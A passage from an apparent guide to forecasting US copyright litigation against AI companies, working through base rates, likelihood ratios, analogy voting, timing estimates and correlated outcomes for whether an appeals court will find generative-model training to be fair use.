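Another method, *simulated interaction*, did better still. People take the roles of the parties and negotiate, and the decision they reach is the forecast. Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that sessions with student role-players predicted the real decision 62% of the time across eight conflicts, while game theorists were right 31% of the time. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reports 60% accuracy for novices across nine conflicts. A forecaster could use this method to predict whether Meta will settle, with one team playing the company and another the authors suing it. It seems less suited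 to predicting a fair use ruling, because a judge has to justify the result from precedent and doesn't bargain over it.

An expert's confidence is a poor way to choose between forecasts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007) summarises a further analysis of unaided forecasts for the eight conflicts. Experts who thought more time was unlikely to change their minds were right in 28% of 68 forecasts, while less confident experts were right in 41% of 35. With so few forecasts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the confident experts knew more.

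### A worked example

Suppose we want to forecast whether the first federal appeals court to rule on training a generative model will find that such training is fair use. The numbers below illustrate the method, and several are rough judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change.

The question needs resolution criteria. *Ross* doesn't count, because the search tool in that case was not generative AI. A ruling that training is fair use counts as "yes" even if the court also rules against pirated downloads or copied outputs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) shows two suits against AI companies already on appeal, one by programmers against GitHub and one by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI. Neither appeal is about fair use, so neither counts.

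A forecast can start with a base rate. In Beebe's count of last opinions, 38.2% found fair use and 46.2% rejected it. The question assumes that the court decides, so the undecided rulings are excluded. The odds are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", which is 38.2 / 46.2, or 0.827. These odds equal a 45% chance.

A forecaster adjusts for each feature of a case by multiplying the odds that the copier wins by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of the copier's past wins that had the feature, divided by the share of the copier's past losses that had it. A ratio above 1 raises the developer's odds of winning.

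- *The company copied works for a machine to process: 2.* Copiers won seven of the ten such cases listed earlier. Those odds, 7 to 3, are 2.8 times the starting odds. Developers' lawyers chose most of the list, so the example uses 2. Nearly all ten copiers took whole works and eight were businesses, so a separate penalty for either feature would count it twice.
- *Licences were on sale: 0.5.* In the 12 technology disputes, this was true of one of the seven defendants who won and all five who lost. The ratio is 1/7, or 0.14. But the two judges who ruled on generative AI refused to count lost training fees, so the example uses a much milder figure.
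- *Two trial judges have already excused such training: 1.5.* Appeals courts left about 69% of fair use rulings standing. If a trial ruling for either side has that chance of matching the appeals court's view, one ruling for a developer has a ratio of 69/31, or 2.2. Two independent rulings would have a ratio of almost 5. But Alsup and Chhabria sit in the same court, and Chhabria blamed the plaintiffs' weak evidence for his result.

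The new odds are 0.827 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.24. Dividing 1.24 by 2.24 converts these odds to a probability of 55%.

A forecaster can compare an estimate with a vote of past cases, in which each case gets as many votes as its similarity rating. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* share one entry because they are so closely related.

| Past case | Main difference from the target | Similarity | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
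| *Bartz* and *Kadrey* (training) | Trial courts | 9 | Yes |
| *Google Books* | An index that wrote nothing new | 6 | Yes |
| *Ross* | A search tool that rivalled the owner's | 6 | No |
| *iParadigms* | Detected plagiarism | 4 | Yes |
| *Texaco* | People read the copies | 4 | No |
| *TVEyes* | Users watched the copies | 4 | No |
| *Sega* | Copied to reach unprotected code | 3 | Yes |
| *MP3.com* | Users heard whole songs | 3 | No |
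| *Internet Archive* | Users read whole books | 3 | No |

Fair use gets 22 of the 42 votes, or 52%. Averaging this with the other method's 55% gives 54%. The average is a little more reliable than either figure alone, but less than it might seem, because both methods use many of the same cases.

Green and Armstrong recommend using the outcome of the top-rated analogy, here fair use, as the forecast instead of taking a vote of this kind. In their tests, the top-rated analogy was right 46% of the time, while four ways of pooling all the analogies, with and without the ratings, were right only 39% or 40% of the time. But their rule gives only an outcome, so anyone who needs a probability has to pool the cases somehow.

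The ratings also depend on who gives them. A rater who shared the Copyright Alliance's low opinion of the developers' precedents might halve the ratings of all the "yes" cases, which would cut the vote to 35%. A rater on the developers' side who halved the "no" cases would raise it to 69%. This is a good reason to recruit several experts, including some from each side.

### How far the answer moves

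The table repeats the calculation from other starting classes. If a class already has a feature, the forecaster must leave out that feature's ratio. The last class comes from the tally of two rulings for fair use and one against in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Fair Use Triangle* (2025). That tally already includes the two judges' rulings, so only the licence ratio applies.

| Starting class | Base rate | Ratios applied | Adjusted | Averaged with the vote |
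|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beebe's decided cases | 45% | 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 | 55% | 54% |
| Ten cases of copying for a machine | 70% | 0.5 × 1.5 | 64% | 58% |
| The same, plus MP3.com, ReDigi and VidAngel | 54% | 0.5 × 1.5 | 47% | 50% |
| Three AI training rulings | 67% | 0.5 | 50% | 51% |

The base rates range from 45% to 70%, but the averaged answers range only from 50% to 58%. Part of that agreement is artificial because every row uses the same vote.

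The licence ratio matters much more than the base rate. If the forecaster uses the 0.14 from the old disputes, the first row's adjusted figure falls from 55% to 26%. If the appeals court ignores training licences, as the two trial judges did, the ratio is 1 and the figure rises to 71%. Studying how the likely appeals courts treat lost licence fees is therefore a better use of a forecaster's time than looking for a better base rate.

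The 54% estimate is close to a coin toss, and reporting it without a range of perhaps 35% to 70% would be misleading. The market prices in the previous section can't be used to check it, because they were mostly for single lawsuits and often counted settlements.

We can make a better estimate once we know which ruling is on appeal. About 69% of trial rulings survive appeal, so a sensible starting point will be a 69% chance that the developer wins the appeal if it won at trial, and 31% if it lost. Today's estimate of 54% is consistent with these figures if the developer has a 60% chance of winning at trial. Even a perfect forecast of Stein's or Lee's ruling would therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about the appeal.

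### When might the ruling come?

A forecaster can treat time in much the same way. *Kadrey*, filed in July 2023, is one of the oldest suits that could produce the ruling. Among earlier disputes, *Diamond* and *Napster* took less than two years to get from filing to a first appeals ruling on the main issue, *Sony* took about five, *Ross* 6.4 and *Google Books* ten. *Kadrey* has already lasted more than three years, so the two quick cases are no longer informative, which leaves three for comparison.

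Three cases can't support an estimate of 0% or 100%. One simple correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary case that met the deadline and one that missed it. If none of the three cases met it, the estimate is 1/5, or 20%.

| Deadline | Age of *Kadrey* | Past disputes decided by that age | Estimate from history | After checking the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 4.5 years | 0 of 3 | 20% | 5% |
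| End of 2028 | 5.5 years | 1 of 3 | 40% | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 7.5 years | 2 of 3 | 60% | 85% |

The last column is a judgment call based on the courts' schedules. Judges have refused two requests for early appeals. Merchant & Gould's *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review* reports that Alsup turned down Anthropic's request in August 2025. In July 2026, Chhabria refused the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' request to appeal his ruling on Meta's downloads, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He called the issue difficult and admitted that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of his Meta cases, which would let the appeals court consider everything "as part of a tidy package".

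That judgment could follow the first trial over Meta's pirated books, in a lawsuit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that Chhabria moved the trial three weeks earlier, to May 3, 2027, and told Meta's lead lawyer that it would go ahead that day. In *Sony*, *Google Books* and *Ross*, the appeals ruling came 19 to 24 months after the trial judge's decision. If Chhabria enters judgment in July 2027, the same interval would put the appeals ruling between February and July 2029. An appealable ruling from Lee or Stein early in 2027 could lead to an appeals ruling a few months sooner, perhaps just before the end of 2028.

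Given the calendar, 2027 is therefore very unlikely, but 2030 is more likely than the history suggests. The question is about the first of several suits to reach that point, which is likely to be faster than a typical suit. The remaining 15% allows for delays and for the leading suits settling one after another.

### Why a hundred suits are not a hundred trials

Well over a hundred suits are pending, but they share judges, defendants and legal questions, so developers may not win close to their expected share, as they would if the outcomes were independent. Stein already has a dozen of the suits, and on October 28, 2026, Chhabria took over three more by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). One appeals ruling on his "tidy package" could decide much of what is in dispute in all of them.

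Suppose 100 suits are waiting for the appeals ruling, which has the 54% chance of favouring developers. Suppose also that developers will win 85% of the suits if it does and 20% if it doesn't. These figures aren't 100% and 0% because the facts vary from suit to suit and a ruling binds only courts in its own circuit.

Developers can expect to win 55 suits on average:

(0.54 × 85) + (0.46 × 20) = 55

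If the suits were independent, developers would almost always win between 45 and 65 of them, close to the average. In this example they almost never do, because they win either about 85 suits or about 20.

Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of suits and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. In the example, *r* is about 0.42, so the 100 suits provide as much information about the developers' underlying chances as two or three independent suits would.

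A settlement can affect the other suits too. Everyone negotiating over pirated books now knows that Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book. If Meta settled before May for much more or much less, other developers would probably pay more or less as well. A settlement can also prevent an appeal that everyone else was waiting for, as Anthropic's did.

The mistake is most expensive for someone who adds up risks across suits, such as an insurer covering several developers. If ten of the suits in the example were independent, developers would have about a 0.03% chance of losing all ten.

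 Because they share the appeals ruling, it is about 5%, or roughly 150 times as high.
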